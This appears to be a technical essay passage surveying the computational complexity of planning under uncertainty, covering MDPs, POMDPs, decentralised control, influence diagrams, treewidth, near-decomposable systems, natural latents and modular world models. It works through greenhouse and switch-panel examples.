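Settling for a nearly best action doesn't help on this panel. The only utilities are 0 and 1, so any method that guaranteed a utility within 0.9 of the best would also find a solution whenever there is one. Accepting a nearly best action would help if the utility were the fraction of conditions met. If each condition is an "or" of three different switches, only one of the eight settings of those switches fails it, so an agent that sets every switch by flipping a coin meets 7/8 of the conditions on average. If the utility were a sum of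 n terms, one for each switch, the agent could choose each switch's setting separately and find the exact best action with 2n evaluations.

### Choosing what to intervene on

Alrajeh, Chockler and Halpern (2020), in *Combining Experts' Causal Judgments*, study a policymaker who wants to end a bad state of affairs by setting variables in a causal model. They define an intervention more narrowly than usual. A setting of some variables counts only if the bad state currently holds, the setting ends it, and no smaller set of variables would be enough. A program can check the first two conditions quickly by solving the model's equations once without the setting and once with it. The third condition makes the full check co-NP-complete. Co-NP is the class of yes-or-no questions where every "no" has a short proof, here a smaller set that works.

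The proof again uses a panel of switches. All the switches start off, including one extra switch that the formula doesn't mention. The bad state is "the formula is false and at least one switch is off". Turning every switch on ends it. A smaller intervention leaves at least one switch off, so it works only if it makes the formula true. Turning them all on is therefore minimal exactly when the formula has no solution.

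Alrajeh and colleagues argue that policymakers rarely face the difficulty in their theorem, because cost and practicality limit them to changing a few variables. If they change at most k variables, a program can try every possible intervention in time that grows like the size of the model to the power k. With thirty yes-or-no variables and k = 3, there are 34,280 interventions, compared with about 2 × 10¹⁴ when any number of variables may change.

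Limiting the search to k changes is reasonable when large interventions are impractical, but it can miss an answer that needs more than k changes. In an example the paper takes from the philosopher David Lewis, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Stopping only one child doesn't save the bottle, so a search with k = 1 finds no way to save it.

### Adding chance

Now suppose the agent sets switches 1 and 2, and then a coin flip sets switch 3. Under the formula above, turning on only switch 1 starts the machine if the coin turns switch 3 on, and turning on only switch 2 starts it if the coin leaves switch 3 off. Turning on both or neither never works. The best expected utility is therefore 1/2. If the agent could see the result of the flip before acting, it could always start the machine.

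With more switches, the agent sets some and coins set the rest, so computing an action's expected utility exactly means counting solutions, which is #P-hard. Deciding whether any setting of the agent's switches gives an expected utility above 1/2 is called E-MAJSAT. Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk prove in *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* that this problem is NP^PP-complete. PP contains yes-or-no versions of counting questions, such as "do more than half of all settings satisfy this formula?" NP^PP contains the questions one could answer by guessing a candidate and checking it using a routine for PP. NP^PP includes the whole polynomial hierarchy and lies inside PSPACE.

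Simulation makes actions much easier to evaluate, but it doesn't remove the difficulty of searching through them. Evaluating one action to within 0.1 with 95% confidence takes 185 runs. If thirty switches can be set in 2³⁰ ways, evaluating every setting to within 0.1, with 95% confidence that all the estimates are that accurate, takes only 1,225 runs per setting, because the number of runs per setting grows with the logarithm of the number of settings. But the agent would have to do those runs for each of about a billion settings.

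The same mixture of choosing and averaging appears in diagnosis. Park and Darwiche (2011), in *Complexity Results and Approximation Strategies for MAP Explanations*, study MAP, the task of finding the most probable values of some variables, given the evidence, while summing over the others. MAP is NP^PP-complete. *MAP Complexity Results and Approximation Methods* (2013) compares it with two simpler tasks. Finding the most probable values of all the variables is NP-complete, because the probability of a complete assignment is easy to compute and only the search is hard. Computing one probability is PP-complete, because it involves summing but no choosing.

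The mixture can be hard even when both simpler tasks are easy. In a polytree, a network with at most one path between any two variables, an agent can do either simpler task quickly. Park and Darwiche prove that MAP is still NP-complete in polytrees and that no fast method can approximate it well in every case. But in their experiments, approximate methods gave accurate answers in many cases, including on networks too complex to solve the simpler tasks exactly.

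### Counting policies

Adding days increases the number of candidate policies much faster than adding switches does. Suppose the greenhouse owner sets the fan to on or off each day and then reads "hot" or "cool" on the thermometer. A policy needs one entry, on or off, for each possible sequence of past readings, which means one entry for the first day, two for the second and four for the third. It doesn't need separate entries for different past fan settings, because the policy and the past readings determine those settings. A policy for five days has 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 entries, so there are 2³¹ deterministic policies, or about 2.1 billion. A policy for ten days has 1,023 entries, so there are 2¹⁰²³ deterministic policies, or about 9 × 10³⁰⁷.

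The owner can avoid comparing whole policies by using dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last day and picks the better setting for each history separately. This takes 1,023 choices for ten days but more than a billion for thirty, and just writing down the thirty-day policy takes as many entries.

In an MDP, the agent sees the state, so the same action is best after any two histories that end in the same state on the same day. With two states and thirty days, the policy needs only 60 entries. The complexity of planning depends largely on whether the agent can merge histories this way and how many states remain afterwards.

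| Problem | What the result assumes | Complexity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MDP with listed states | The agent sees the state | P-complete |
| MDP described by features | The agent sees the state; no short limit on the number of steps | EXP-complete |
| STRIPS planning | States described by features; known start; every action has a certain effect | PSPACE-complete |
| Finite-horizon POMDP | Listed states; imperfect observations; a limited number of steps | PSPACE-complete |
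| Infinite-horizon POMDP | The question is whether some policy reaches a given value exactly | Undecidable |
| Decentralised POMDP | Two or more agents with one goal and separate observations; a limited number of steps | NEXP-complete |

NEXP is like NP, but allows exponentially long proofs and exponential time to check them. An MDP described by features appears harder in the table than a POMDP with listed states only because a list of states can be exponentially longer than a list of features. MDPs and POMDPs should therefore be compared with their states described in the same way.

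### When the agent sees the state

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987) that solving an MDP with listed states is P-complete. The problem is therefore tractable, but it is among the hardest in P, and parallel processors probably can't speed it up much. For one greenhouse with 4 states and 3 actions, planning a year takes about 4 × 3 × 4 × 365 = 17,520 multiplications. For ten greenhouses, the same method applied to joint states and actions takes about 2.4 × 10¹⁹.

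Littman and colleagues report that if the owner describes the greenhouses by features instead, deciding whether a good enough policy exists is EXP-complete in general. No polynomial-time method therefore exists for this problem. If the plan may take only a polynomial number of steps, the problem is PSPACE-complete.

These results allow policies of any size. Littman and colleagues argue that knowing a policy exists is of little use if it is too long to write down, so they ask for plans no longer than the description of the problem. In their example of building a sand castle, each attempt to dig a protective moat succeeds with probability 1/2. Building the castle succeeds with probability 1/2 if there is a moat and 1/4 if there isn't. The fixed plan "dig, dig, build" succeeds with probability 0.4375. A conditional plan that digs until there is a moat, up to three times, and then builds succeeds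 with probability 0.46875 and digs only 1.75 times on average. A plan that can repeat its steps will eventually succeed.

Looking only for a short fixed or conditional plan lowers the complexity from EXP-complete to NP^PP-complete when the problem is described by features, but raises it from P-complete to NP-complete when the states are listed. The complexity rises in the second case because a short plan has to use the same action in many different states, so the agent can't choose the best action for each state separately, as it could with an unrestricted policy.

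Classical planning removes chance. In STRIPS, its standard notation, a state is a set of true facts. Each action requires certain facts to be true, and it makes some facts true and others false. The agent has to find a sequence of actions that leads from the start to a goal. Boutilier and colleagues treat this problem as a special case of an MDP. Bylander proved in 1994 that deciding whether such a plan exists is PSPACE-complete.

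Finding the best plan is hard partly because even the shortest plan can be extremely long, including when the rules of the problem fit on a page. Suppose an agent has a row of n switches. It can turn a switch on only when every switch to its right is on, and doing so turns all of those off. Getting from all off to all on then takes 2ⁿ − 1 actions, because the switches count upwards in binary. With thirty switches, that is more than a billion actions.

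A program can decide whether a plan exists without storing the plan. For each possible halfway state, it checks whether the first half of the steps can reach that state and the second half can get from there to the goal. It checks each half in the same way, reusing its memory. This takes little memory but may take a very long time.

More expressive descriptions of actions make planning even harder. In *Planning for Conjunctive Goals*, Chapman (1985) argued that the planners of his time were efficient only because they described actions by simple lists of facts added and deleted, and that this drastically limited their use. He proved theorems suggesting that no efficient general-purpose planner could handle more expressive descriptions.

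### When the state is hidden

Hiding a single fact can make a small problem hard. Suppose the machine secretly picks one of the formula's conditions at random. The agent then sets the switches one by one and gets a reward if its setting meets that condition. If the agent could see the condition, it would only have to set one switch correctly. Because it can't, it can be certain of the reward only by meeting every condition, which means solving the formula.

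Littman and colleagues use this construction to show that finding a good fixed plan is NP-hard even when the states are listed explicitly, and note that Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis used a similar one. Each state only has to record which condition the machine picked, which switch comes next and whether the agent has met the condition yet, so the example with three conditions and three switches needs only 27 states. If coins set every other switch and the agent sees the results as it goes, it needs a policy that wins for every sequence of coin flips. Deciding whether such a policy exists is PSPACE-hard.

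Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that solving finite-horizon POMDPs is PSPACE-complete. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, point out that this result showed hardness only for computing answers to within an exponentially small error. Later researchers proved that estimating the best value to within a fixed error is also PSPACE-hard.

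An agent could limit itself to policies that look only at the latest observation. Limited-memory influence diagrams can represent this restriction as a graph. These policies are short, but the best of them may be far worse than the best policy overall, and finding the best short one is still NP-hard. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* shows that restricting the agent to small policies lowers the complexity of POMDPs from PSPACE-complete to NP^PP-complete.

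Madani, Hanks and Condon proved that when a POMDP has no last step, no program can always decide whether some policy reaches a given value, even if the agent discounts later rewards. But discounting makes this less of a problem in practice. If each reward lies between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, everything after the first 66 steps adds less than 0.01 to the value. An agent that accepts that error has a finite problem, and the undecidable part is distinguishing a value exactly at the threshold from one arbitrarily close to it. The finite problem is still enormous, since a policy for 66 steps with two possible observations at each step has about 7 × 10¹⁹ entries.

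### When several agents see different things

In a decentralised POMDP, several agents share one goal, but each acts only on its own observations. Suppose two assistants work in separate greenhouses that share a battery, and each sees only their own thermometer. Over five days, each has 2³¹ policies, so there are 2⁶² pairs of policies. A single controller who could read both thermometers and set both fans would have 4³⁴¹ (2⁶⁸²) policies.

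The controller has far more policies to choose from, but its problem is easier because it can work out the best pair of fan settings for each history of readings. An assistant who reads "hot" can't work out the best setting alone, because it depends on what the other assistant will do after readings that the first can't see. Changing one entry in one assistant's policy can change the best entries throughout the other's, so the assistants have to plan both policies together.

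Bernstein and colleagues proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2002) that finite-horizon decentralised control is NEXP-complete for two or more agents. Because P and NEXP are known to differ, no polynomial-time algorithm can solve this problem. The same conclusion for a finite-horizon POMDP with one agent depends on the unproved belief that P and PSPACE differ.

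*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process* (2026) attributes the extra difficulty to the lack of a shared belief about the state, and notes that a channel that makes all observations public turns the problem back into one for a single controller. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, find that adding communication doesn't lower the worst-case complexity of any class they study. The two findings are compatible if the channel is optional, because the agents then also have to decide what to send and when, and in the worst case the penalty for sending any message may exceed its benefit.

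### From worst cases to real agents

These theorems concern worst cases, so anyone applying one to a particular agent has to argue that the agent's problems resemble those in the proof.

Golowich and colleagues find that the simpler hard examples in the proofs for POMDPs give the agent no information about the hidden state, as when the machine picks a secret condition. They therefore ask what happens if every observation is at least somewhat informative. They call a POMDP γ-observable if, for any two beliefs about the state, the distance between the resulting distributions of observations is at least γ times the distance between the beliefs. Distance here is the sum of the absolute differences in probability. For two states, a thermometer that is right 90% of the time has γ = 0.8, and one that is right 75% of the time has γ = 0.5. The condition doesn't restrict how the state changes. The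 agent often can't control that, but it may be able to improve its observations by buying a better thermometer.

Under this condition, an agent's starting belief soon stops mattering. Suppose one observer starts from the correct belief and another starts by treating all S states as equally likely. After t steps, the expected distance between their beliefs is at most (1 − γ⁴)ᵗ S. This bound falls below 0.1 after 6 readings with the better thermometer and after 47 with the worse one. The agent can therefore plan using only its recent history and still do nearly as well as the best policy.

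The resulting algorithm takes quasipolynomial time, so the exponent grows with the logarithm of the problem's size. A method that takes n to the power log₂ n steps needs about 10³⁰ steps when n is 1,000. That is far fewer than the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰¹) steps of a method that takes 2ⁿ, but still too many to carry out. Golowich and colleagues also show that no algorithm can do much better if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true, the widely held belief that solving logical formulas takes exponential time in the worst case.

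Golowich and colleagues show that planning can still take exponential time under the weaker condition that every pair of states produces different observations, again assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Under this condition, two different beliefs about the state can still predict the same observations. Suppose a sensor never reads "high" in a cold room, does so half the time in a mild room and always does so in a hot one. Any two of these states are easy to tell apart over several readings. But an agent that thinks the room is equally likely to be cold or hot gives the next reading a one-half chance of being "high", and so does an agent that is certain the room is mild.

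*Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026) gives a condition that covers more cases. A POMDP is ρ-decodable if some rule for guessing the state from the current observation is right with probability at least ρ, whatever the true state is. The three-room sensor qualifies with ρ = 1/2. After "high" the agent guesses hot or mild with equal probability, and after "low" it guesses cold or mild with equal probability, so it is right half the time in each room.

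With ρ = 1/2, an agent that makes ten guesses has less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting all of them wrong. If it knew when it had last guessed correctly, it could forget everything before that and update from there. It doesn't know, so the algorithm stores the recent actions, observations and guesses, and a probability for each possible time of the last correct guess. Rounding those probabilities leaves a finite table that the agent can solve by working backwards in time. For any fixed ρ, this gives a near-optimal plan in quasipolynomial time.

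An agent can compute the largest possible ρ in polynomial time, so it can check before planning whether its problem is in the easier family. Dobson and colleagues prove that computing the best γ is NP-hard. But ρ can be very small. If the observations don't help distinguish between 1,000 equally plausible states, the agent can do no better than guess at random, so ρ is 1/1,000 and the guarantee is useless.

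Informative observations also don't reduce the number of states. Both algorithms' running time depends on the number of listed states, and ten greenhouses have over a million. Even a perfect thermometer in every greenhouse would only turn the POMDP into an MDP, and solving that is still EXP-complete when the owner describes it by features.

Planning for a team can also be easier when one agent's actions don't affect another's state or observations. Goldman and Zilberstein show that combining this kind of independence with suitable goals gives classes of problems that range from NEXP down to P, and they give two polynomial-time algorithms for useful cases. There is weaker evidence, from experiments, that typical problems may be easier than the worst ones. Littman and colleagues mention early tests in which random counting problems behaved much like random NP problems, which suggests that the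 practical methods used for NP might work on them too. But random problems may not resemble the ones an agent faces.

The theorems limit how any successful planner can work, whether it was designed or learned from experience. If it does well on large problems in reasonable time, those problems must have some structure that makes them easier than the worst case, and the planner must be using it. Ten sealed greenhouses, for example, are an instance of an EXP-complete problem, but if the total loss is just the sum of each greenhouse's loss, the owner can solve them as ten separate problems with 81 policies each.

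## Independent parts and narrow connections between them

The owner of ten sealed greenhouses can plan for each one separately without getting a worse result. If the greenhouses affect each other but each interacts with only a few others, the owner can often still find the exact best action with little computation. Much of this reduction in computation can disappear when the owner has to act without seeing or remembering enough.

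### Separate problems

Suppose a problem has n parts, each with its own state sᵢ and action aᵢ, and that it meets these conditions:

- The probabilities of a part's next state depend only on that part's current state and action.
- The total reward is a sum, R₁(s₁, a₁) + … + Rₙ(sₙ, aₙ).
- The agent may combine any action in one part with any actions in the others.

Then an agent that sees every state does best by following the best policy for each part. It gains nothing by letting its action in one part depend on the state of another.

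The proof works backwards from the last day. On that day, each action appears in only one term of the sum, so the agent maximises the sum by maximising each term. The best total is therefore also a sum, V₁(s₁) + … + Vₙ(sₙ), with one term per part. On the day before, the value of a joint action is

Σᵢ [ Rᵢ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + γ E(Vᵢ(sᵢ′) | sᵢ, do(aᵢ)) ]

because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations. Again each action appears in only one term, so the same argument covers this day and every earlier one. If there is no last day, discounting makes the distant rewards negligible and the result still holds.

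The owner therefore has to consider 10 × 12 = 120 state-action pairs instead of about 62 billion.

The proof never multiplies probabilities from different greenhouses, so it holds even if the same heatwave hits all of them. But it does require the owner to observe the state of each greenhouse. If the thermometers are unreliable, a reading from one greenhouse is also evidence about the weather in the others, and an owner who treats the greenhouses separately ignores that evidence.

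The reward also has to be a sum of the parts' rewards. Suppose each of two greenhouses can grow a safe crop that earns 10, or a risky one that earns 25 half the time and nothing otherwise. The risky crop earns 12.5 on average, so it is better for each greenhouse alone. But suppose the owner also loses 20 if both greenhouses earn nothing, because the rent is due. Two risky crops are then worth 25 − 0.25 × 20 = 20, the same as two safe crops, while one of each is worth 22.5. The owner should therefore treat the greenhouses differently, even though they are identical and don't affect each other. A shared battery causes a similar problem by breaking the third condition.

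### Removing one greenhouse at a time

Now suppose the greenhouses stand in a row and each affects only its neighbours, for example by blowing humid air into them. The owner sees the states and wants the best joint action for one day. The expected profit is a sum of terms, one for each pair of neighbours. Each pair has 3 × 3 = 9 combinations of actions, and ten greenhouses make nine pairs, so 81 table entries describe the whole problem. Trying every joint action would mean checking 3¹⁰ = 59,049 of them.

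With three greenhouses, there are two tables. The first gives the expected profit from greenhouses 1 and 2:

| | 2: fan | 2: water | 2: nothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1: fan | 4 | 7 | 5 |
| 1: water | 6 | 3 | 8 |
| 1: nothing | 2 | 5 | 4 |

The second gives the expected profit from greenhouses 2 and 3:

| | 3: fan | 3: water | 3: nothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2: fan | 9 | 4 | 6 |
| 2: water | 3 | 5 | 2 |
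| 2: nothing | 4 | 1 | 3 |

Greenhouse 1 appears only in the first table, so the owner can choose its best action for each possible action in greenhouse 2 and ignore greenhouse 3. If the owner runs the fan in greenhouse 2, watering greenhouse 1 is best and gives 6. If the owner waters greenhouse 2, running the fan in greenhouse 1 is best and gives 7. If the owner does nothing in greenhouse 2, watering greenhouse 1 is best and gives 8. The owner writes down these three numbers and the actions behind them, and can then leave greenhouse 1 out of the rest of the calculation.

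The owner then adds 6, 7 and 8 to the three rows of the second table:

| | 3: fan | 3: water | 3: nothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2: fan | 15 | 10 | 12 |
| 2: water | 10 | 12 | 9 |
| 2: nothing | 12 | 9 | 11 |

Taking the best entry in each column removes greenhouse 2 and leaves 15, 12 and 12. The highest is 15, with the fan on in greenhouse 3. According to the notes, the matching choices are the fan in greenhouse 2 and water in greenhouse 1, and this plan earns 9 + 6 = 15.

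An owner who took the best entry in the first table and then chose the best action for greenhouse 3 given that choice would earn only 8 + 4 = 12. Variable elimination avoids this mistake because it keeps the best result for every action in greenhouse 2 until it has accounted for that action's effect on greenhouse 3. The method is exact because a term that doesn't involve a₁ can move outside the maximum over a₁. With a hundred greenhouses in a row, the owner needs to compute 891 table entries instead of comparing about 5 × 10⁴⁷ joint actions.

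This saving doesn't automatically extend to planning over many days, which can remain hard even when each greenhouse affects only its neighbours. Tomorrow's best joint action and the profit it earns both depend on tomorrow's states along the whole row. An owner planning two days ahead therefore has to average a profit that usually isn't a sum of small tables.

### Treewidth

Jensen, Jensen and Dittmer (2013), in *From Influence Diagrams to Junction Trees*, describe the general procedure. To remove a variable, a program combines every table that includes it into one, then sums or maximises the variable out, leaving a new table over the variable's neighbours. The size of a table grows exponentially with the number of variables in it, so the amount of computation depends mostly on the largest table the program has to build.

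Treewidth measures this. To define it, we first link every two variables that share a table. In a Bayesian network, this means linking each variable to its parents and the parents to each other. We then remove the variables one at a time, each time linking the removed variable's remaining neighbours to each other. The width of a removal order is the largest number of neighbours any variable had when removed. The treewidth is the smallest width that any order achieves.

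If each variable has k values and the order has width w, no table needs more than kʷ⁺¹ entries, so removing n variables takes time of order n × kʷ⁺¹. For a hundred greenhouses with three actions each, the arrangement makes an enormous difference:

| Arrangement | Treewidth | Entries in the largest table |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Row | 1 | 9 |
| Ring | 2 | 27 |
| 10 × 10 grid, each linked to those beside it | 10 | 177,147 |
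| Every greenhouse linked to every other | 99 | about 5 × 10⁴⁷ |

The order of removal also matters. Suppose the hundred greenhouses interact only through a water tank with three settings. If the owner removes the greenhouses first, no table has more than 9 entries, but removing the tank first links all the greenhouses to each other, and the method then saves no computation. Jensen and colleagues note that finding the best order is NP-hard, though simple rules of thumb often find a good one.

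### Influence diagrams

Influence diagrams, which Howard and Matheson introduced in 1981, extend Bayesian networks to decisions. They have chance variables, decision variables, and value variables whose utilities add up to the total utility. An arrow from a variable into a decision means that the agent knows the variable's value when it decides. Traditionally, people have used these diagrams for a single agent that remembers everything it has seen and done.

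Variable elimination works on influence diagrams, but the agent has to keep the sums and maximums in the right order. It first sums out the variables it will never observe, then works backwards from its last decision.

This restriction can greatly increase the computation required. Suppose the weather in a greenhouse depends on the previous day's weather, and the owner sees only an unreliable reading each day. Without decisions, the graph has treewidth 1. But an owner who sets a fan each day has to sum out the hidden weather before choosing any settings, which links all the readings to each other. Ten days of readings need a table with 1,024 entries, and a hundred days need about 10³⁰.

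Sometimes a few variables summarise the past. Jensen and colleagues work through a diagram with four decisions. Before the second decision, the agent has observed several variables, but only one of them matters for that decision. Their program identifies that variable from the graph and leaves the others out of the decision's policy.

### Forgetting

If no such summary exists, the agent could limit what it remembers. A limited-memory influence diagram allows this by leaving out some arrows into decisions. The same diagrams can describe a team whose members act on different information.

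*Solving Limited Memory Influence Diagrams* (Mauá, de Campos and Zaffalon, 2011) illustrates this with a game. Participants in separate rooms each choose to add a ball to an urn or remove one, and the team wins if the urn ends up empty. Removing a ball from an empty urn puts two balls in, and adding one to an urn that already holds two does nothing. Suppose there are three participants and the urn is equally likely to start with zero, one or two balls. They can always win if each of them can see the urn, but if none can, their best plan is add, remove, remove, which wins two times out of three. Four participants can always win without looking, by choosing add, add, remove, remove.

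If the participants can see the urn, knowing what the others chose doesn't help them, because the number of balls already contains everything relevant. The solver can delete the arrows that represent this knowledge and still find the best strategy. In general, an agent can forget information without doing worse if what it still sees is enough to choose the best action.

Forgetting makes each policy shorter but can make the best one harder to find. Mauá and colleagues prove that deciding whether a limited-memory diagram has a strategy whose expected utility exceeds a given value is NP-complete, even when the treewidth is 2, no variable has more than three states and the graph has no loops, ignoring the direction of its arrows. They translate the partition problem, which asks whether a list of numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums, into this one.

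One can see how this works with a greenhouse that has one of two pests, A or B, with equal probability. Several assistants treat it in turn, each choosing which pest to aim at, and none of them sees the results or knows what the others chose. Treatment i has a strength aᵢ. If it is aimed at the pest that is present, the pest survives with probability 2^(−aᵢ), and otherwise the treatment does nothing. If the strengths aimed at A add up to S_A and those aimed at B add up to S_B, the pest survives all the treatments with probability

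½ × 2^(−S_A) + ½ × 2^(−S_B)

The total S_A + S_B is fixed, so this is lowest when the two sums are equal. With strengths 3, 2 and 1, aiming the first treatment at A and the other two at B leaves the pest alive with probability 1/8. Aiming all three at A leaves it alive with probability 0.51. An agent that could always find the best plan could therefore tell whether any list of numbers splits evenly. (A full proof also scales and rounds the numbers, so that the probabilities are short enough to write down.)

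The greenhouse has only three states: pest A, pest B or no pest. If the assistants could see which pest was there, they would all aim at it and the problem would be trivial. If they could see only each other's choices, the last of n assistants could work out the best response to each possible history, but would need a policy with 2ⁿ⁻¹ entries. With no information, each policy is a single choice, but dynamic programming fails because the assistants have to plan all their choices together, as in a decentralised POMDP.

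### How well an agent can approximate

Mauá, de Campos and Zaffalon (2012), in *The Complexity of Approximately Solving Influence Diagrams*, explain that even finding an approximate answer is intractable in general. If variables may have any number of states, then unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a strategy within a factor of 2^θ of the best, even at low treewidth. Here θ is the number of probabilities and utilities in the problem, so with a hundred of them the factor is about 10³⁰.

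Repetition can make the gap this large. Suppose the machine that secretly picks one of a formula's conditions has ten to choose from. The agent can always win if the formula has a solution, and otherwise wins at most nine times in ten. If the agent is rewarded only for winning a thousand rounds in a row, with new switches each time, its best chance of reward is 1 if the formula has a solution and at most about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶ if it doesn't. Even a very poor approximation of that chance would distinguish the two cases. The machine needs separate states to record which condition it picked, so the number of states grows with the formula.

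Mauá and colleagues show that approximation becomes tractable if both the treewidth and the number of states per variable stay below fixed limits. For any ε, their method finds a strategy whose value is within a factor of 1 + ε of the best, in time polynomial in the size of the problem and in 1/ε. In the pest example, each partial plan determines the probability that A is present and alive and the probability that B is. If two partial plans give almost the same pair of probabilities, the method keeps only one. It sets the tolerance at each step low enough that the error factors multiply to at most 1 + ε.

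This method is mostly of theoretical interest. The bound on the number of partial plans has an exponent of kʷ, which is 9 for three states and treewidth 2. With that exponent, ten variables, a description 1,000 bits long and a permitted error of 10%, the bound is of order 10⁵⁴. Mauá and colleagues don't expect the method to be practical for problems of any reasonable size.

Their exact algorithm from 2011 discards a partial strategy whenever another is at least as good whatever happens in the rest of the problem. It has a weaker guarantee, since it can take exponential time. On the pest problem it would discard very little, because any plan that is better against A is worse against B. But in experiments it solved randomly generated problems with up to 150 variables and 10⁶⁴ strategies.

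### Weak connections

These methods need a graph with few connections, and real systems often have many weak ones. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) argued that many complex systems are nearly decomposable, meaning that interactions within each part are much stronger than interactions between parts. His two main claims about such systems, quoted in the blog post *Complex systems* (2011), are that each part behaves almost independently of the others in the short run and depends on them only "in an aggregate way" in the long run.

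Psych Safety's *The Architecture of Complexity* summarises Simon's example of heat flowing between the rooms of an insulated building. To put numbers on a similar case, suppose two buildings have two rooms each. Every hour, the temperature difference between rooms in the same building shrinks by 81%, while the difference between the two buildings' averages shrinks by only 2%. The rooms in the first building start at 30 and 20 degrees, and the second building averages 15. After three hours, the first building's rooms are within 0.07 degrees of each other, but the buildings' averages still differ by 9.4 degrees. That difference takes about 34 hours to halve. For the first few hours, one can predict the temperatures in each building almost as if the other weren't there. After that, one needs only the average temperature of each building.

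Ando and Simon (1961), in *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*, formalised this for systems described by a matrix. As the connections between parts approach zero, such a system behaves like a set of independent parts combined with a small system that has one variable per part. Courtois (1975), in *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems*, showed how the error in this approximation depends on both the strongest connection between parts and properties of the parts themselves.

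These theorems apply to systems with weak connections. The claim that the world is full of such systems is separate and empirical. According to Psych Safety, Simon called it an "empty world", where most things are only weakly connected to most others. *Simon on complexity* (2013) objects that the 1962 essay left out non-linearity. In a chaotic system, a tiny difference at the start can lead to a large one later, so a weak influence from another part may eventually have a large effect. This is a good objection to predicting exactly what a chaotic part will do, but it has less force if the agent needs only averages. For example, a slight push may completely change the weather on a particular day next month without much changing the climate.

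A weak connection can also reverse a decision while hardly changing predictions. Suppose one greenhouse has blight, and spraying costs 5. Without spraying, the blight would cause a loss of 4 in that greenhouse, so an owner who considers it in isolation won't spray. But the blight also has a 1% chance of spreading to each of nine other greenhouses, where it would destroy a crop worth 100. That adds an expected loss of 9, so the owner should spray, even though ignoring the connection changes the forecast for each of the other greenhouses by only one percentage point.

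### Natural latents

Simon's long-run claim says that one part needs only a summary of another. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give conditions under which the summary is essentially unique. A latent variable is one that an agent adds to its model to explain what it observes. Suppose an agent observes two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. A latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

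- **Mediation:** X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, so Λ accounts for everything they have in common.
- **Redundancy:** either part alone is enough to work out Λ.

A standard example is a gas that has settled to a constant temperature. Measuring any reasonably large chunk of the gas gives the temperature. Once we know the temperature, we can learn almost nothing more about the detailed state of one chunk from the detailed state of a distant one.

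The main theorem is that any variable meeting the mediation condition determines any variable meeting the redundancy condition. The exact version has a short proof. Suppose Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂, and Λ′ is redundant, so that one can calculate Λ′ from X₁ alone or from X₂ alone. X₁ and X₂ are independent once Λ is fixed, so the two calculations are independent too. Independent quantities must be constant if they are always equal, and the two calculations always give the same answer, so fixing Λ also fixes Λ′.

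A natural latent is therefore the smallest variable that mediates between X₁ and X₂, and any two natural latents carry the same information. Two agents might make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ and each have a latent that mediates between these variables. If one agent's latent is natural, that agent can be sure that the other's latent determines its own. Only natural latents give this guarantee, because the other agent might use X₁ or X₂ itself as its latent.

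The theorem also holds approximately. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Somebody flips it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then repeats this. Someone who has seen one batch has, on average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty left about the majority in the other, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin flip. The theorem then implies that someone who knew the bias would have at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority.

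An exact natural latent exists only if some quantity that one can calculate from either part makes the two parts independent. Wentworth and Lorell argue informally, without a proof, that the gas has an approximate one. They also expect many different minds to end up using natural latents, because a system with limited room for information would tend to keep the smallest sufficient summary. In support, they point out that children learn words from a few examples and that neural networks seem to contain many concepts that people recognise. This is evidence that minds share concepts, but it doesn't show that those concepts meet the two conditions. Many everyday concepts don't meet them in any simple way. For example, one can't tell from a single atom of a dog that it belongs to a dog.

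The theorem also concerns only what an agent observes, not what would happen if it intervened. Suppose two greenhouses have accurate thermometers and the same weather. Whether the day is hot is then a natural latent, since either thermometer shows it. If the owner turns on a heater in the first greenhouse, the thermometer there no longer shows whether the day is hot, and the redundancy condition fails. To use a latent to compare actions, an agent has to check that the conditions still hold under each do(a).

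The latent may also leave out information the agent cares about. The temperature of a gas is enough to predict one chunk of it from another, but not to decide how to bet on where a particular molecule is.

### Modular world models

Boyd, Nowak and colleagues (2025), in *From monoliths to modules*, include actions from the start. They represent the world as a transducer, a process with a hidden memory that turns a sequence of inputs, such as actions, into a sequence of outputs, such as observations and rewards. POMDPs are a special case. Small transducers can be connected to make a large one, and multiplying their numbers of memory states gives the number in the large one. Ten greenhouses with four memory states each make a transducer with over a million states. Boyd and colleagues ask how to recover the small transducers from the large one.

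Their test relies on the fact that an output can't depend on inputs that haven't arrived yet. It treats all variables outside a chosen set as that set's inputs. If the set's past values carry information about future inputs that past inputs don't, the set can't be a module driven by those inputs. Boyd and colleagues call the total of this information acausality, and prove that a set can be such a module exactly when its acausality is zero. The algorithm finds the smallest set that passes, removes it as a module and repeats this on the rest. The result is a network in which influence flows only one way, though other such networks may be possible.

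They also prove that if each module is the smallest model that predicts its own outputs as well as possible, then the whole network is too. An agent could therefore learn the modules separately, in parallel, and combine them without storing anything unnecessary.

These results assume that a process has a modular structure, and don't establish how often real environments have one. Boyd and colleagues didn't test the method on any real environment, although they hope it will help people understand the world models in which developers test AI systems. The calculation can be intractable because it needs probabilities over long histories, and a brute-force search for the smallest set has to check exponentially many sets. Boyd and colleagues also warn that the benefit depends on the modules being truly independent, not just approximately separate.

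The paper leaves out feedback, which is the restriction that matters most for decisions. It assumes that past outputs don't influence future inputs, but an agent following a policy chooses its next action in response to what it has observed. The theorems therefore cover how the world responds to a sequence of actions fixed in advance. Boyd and colleagues leave the extension to feedback for future work.

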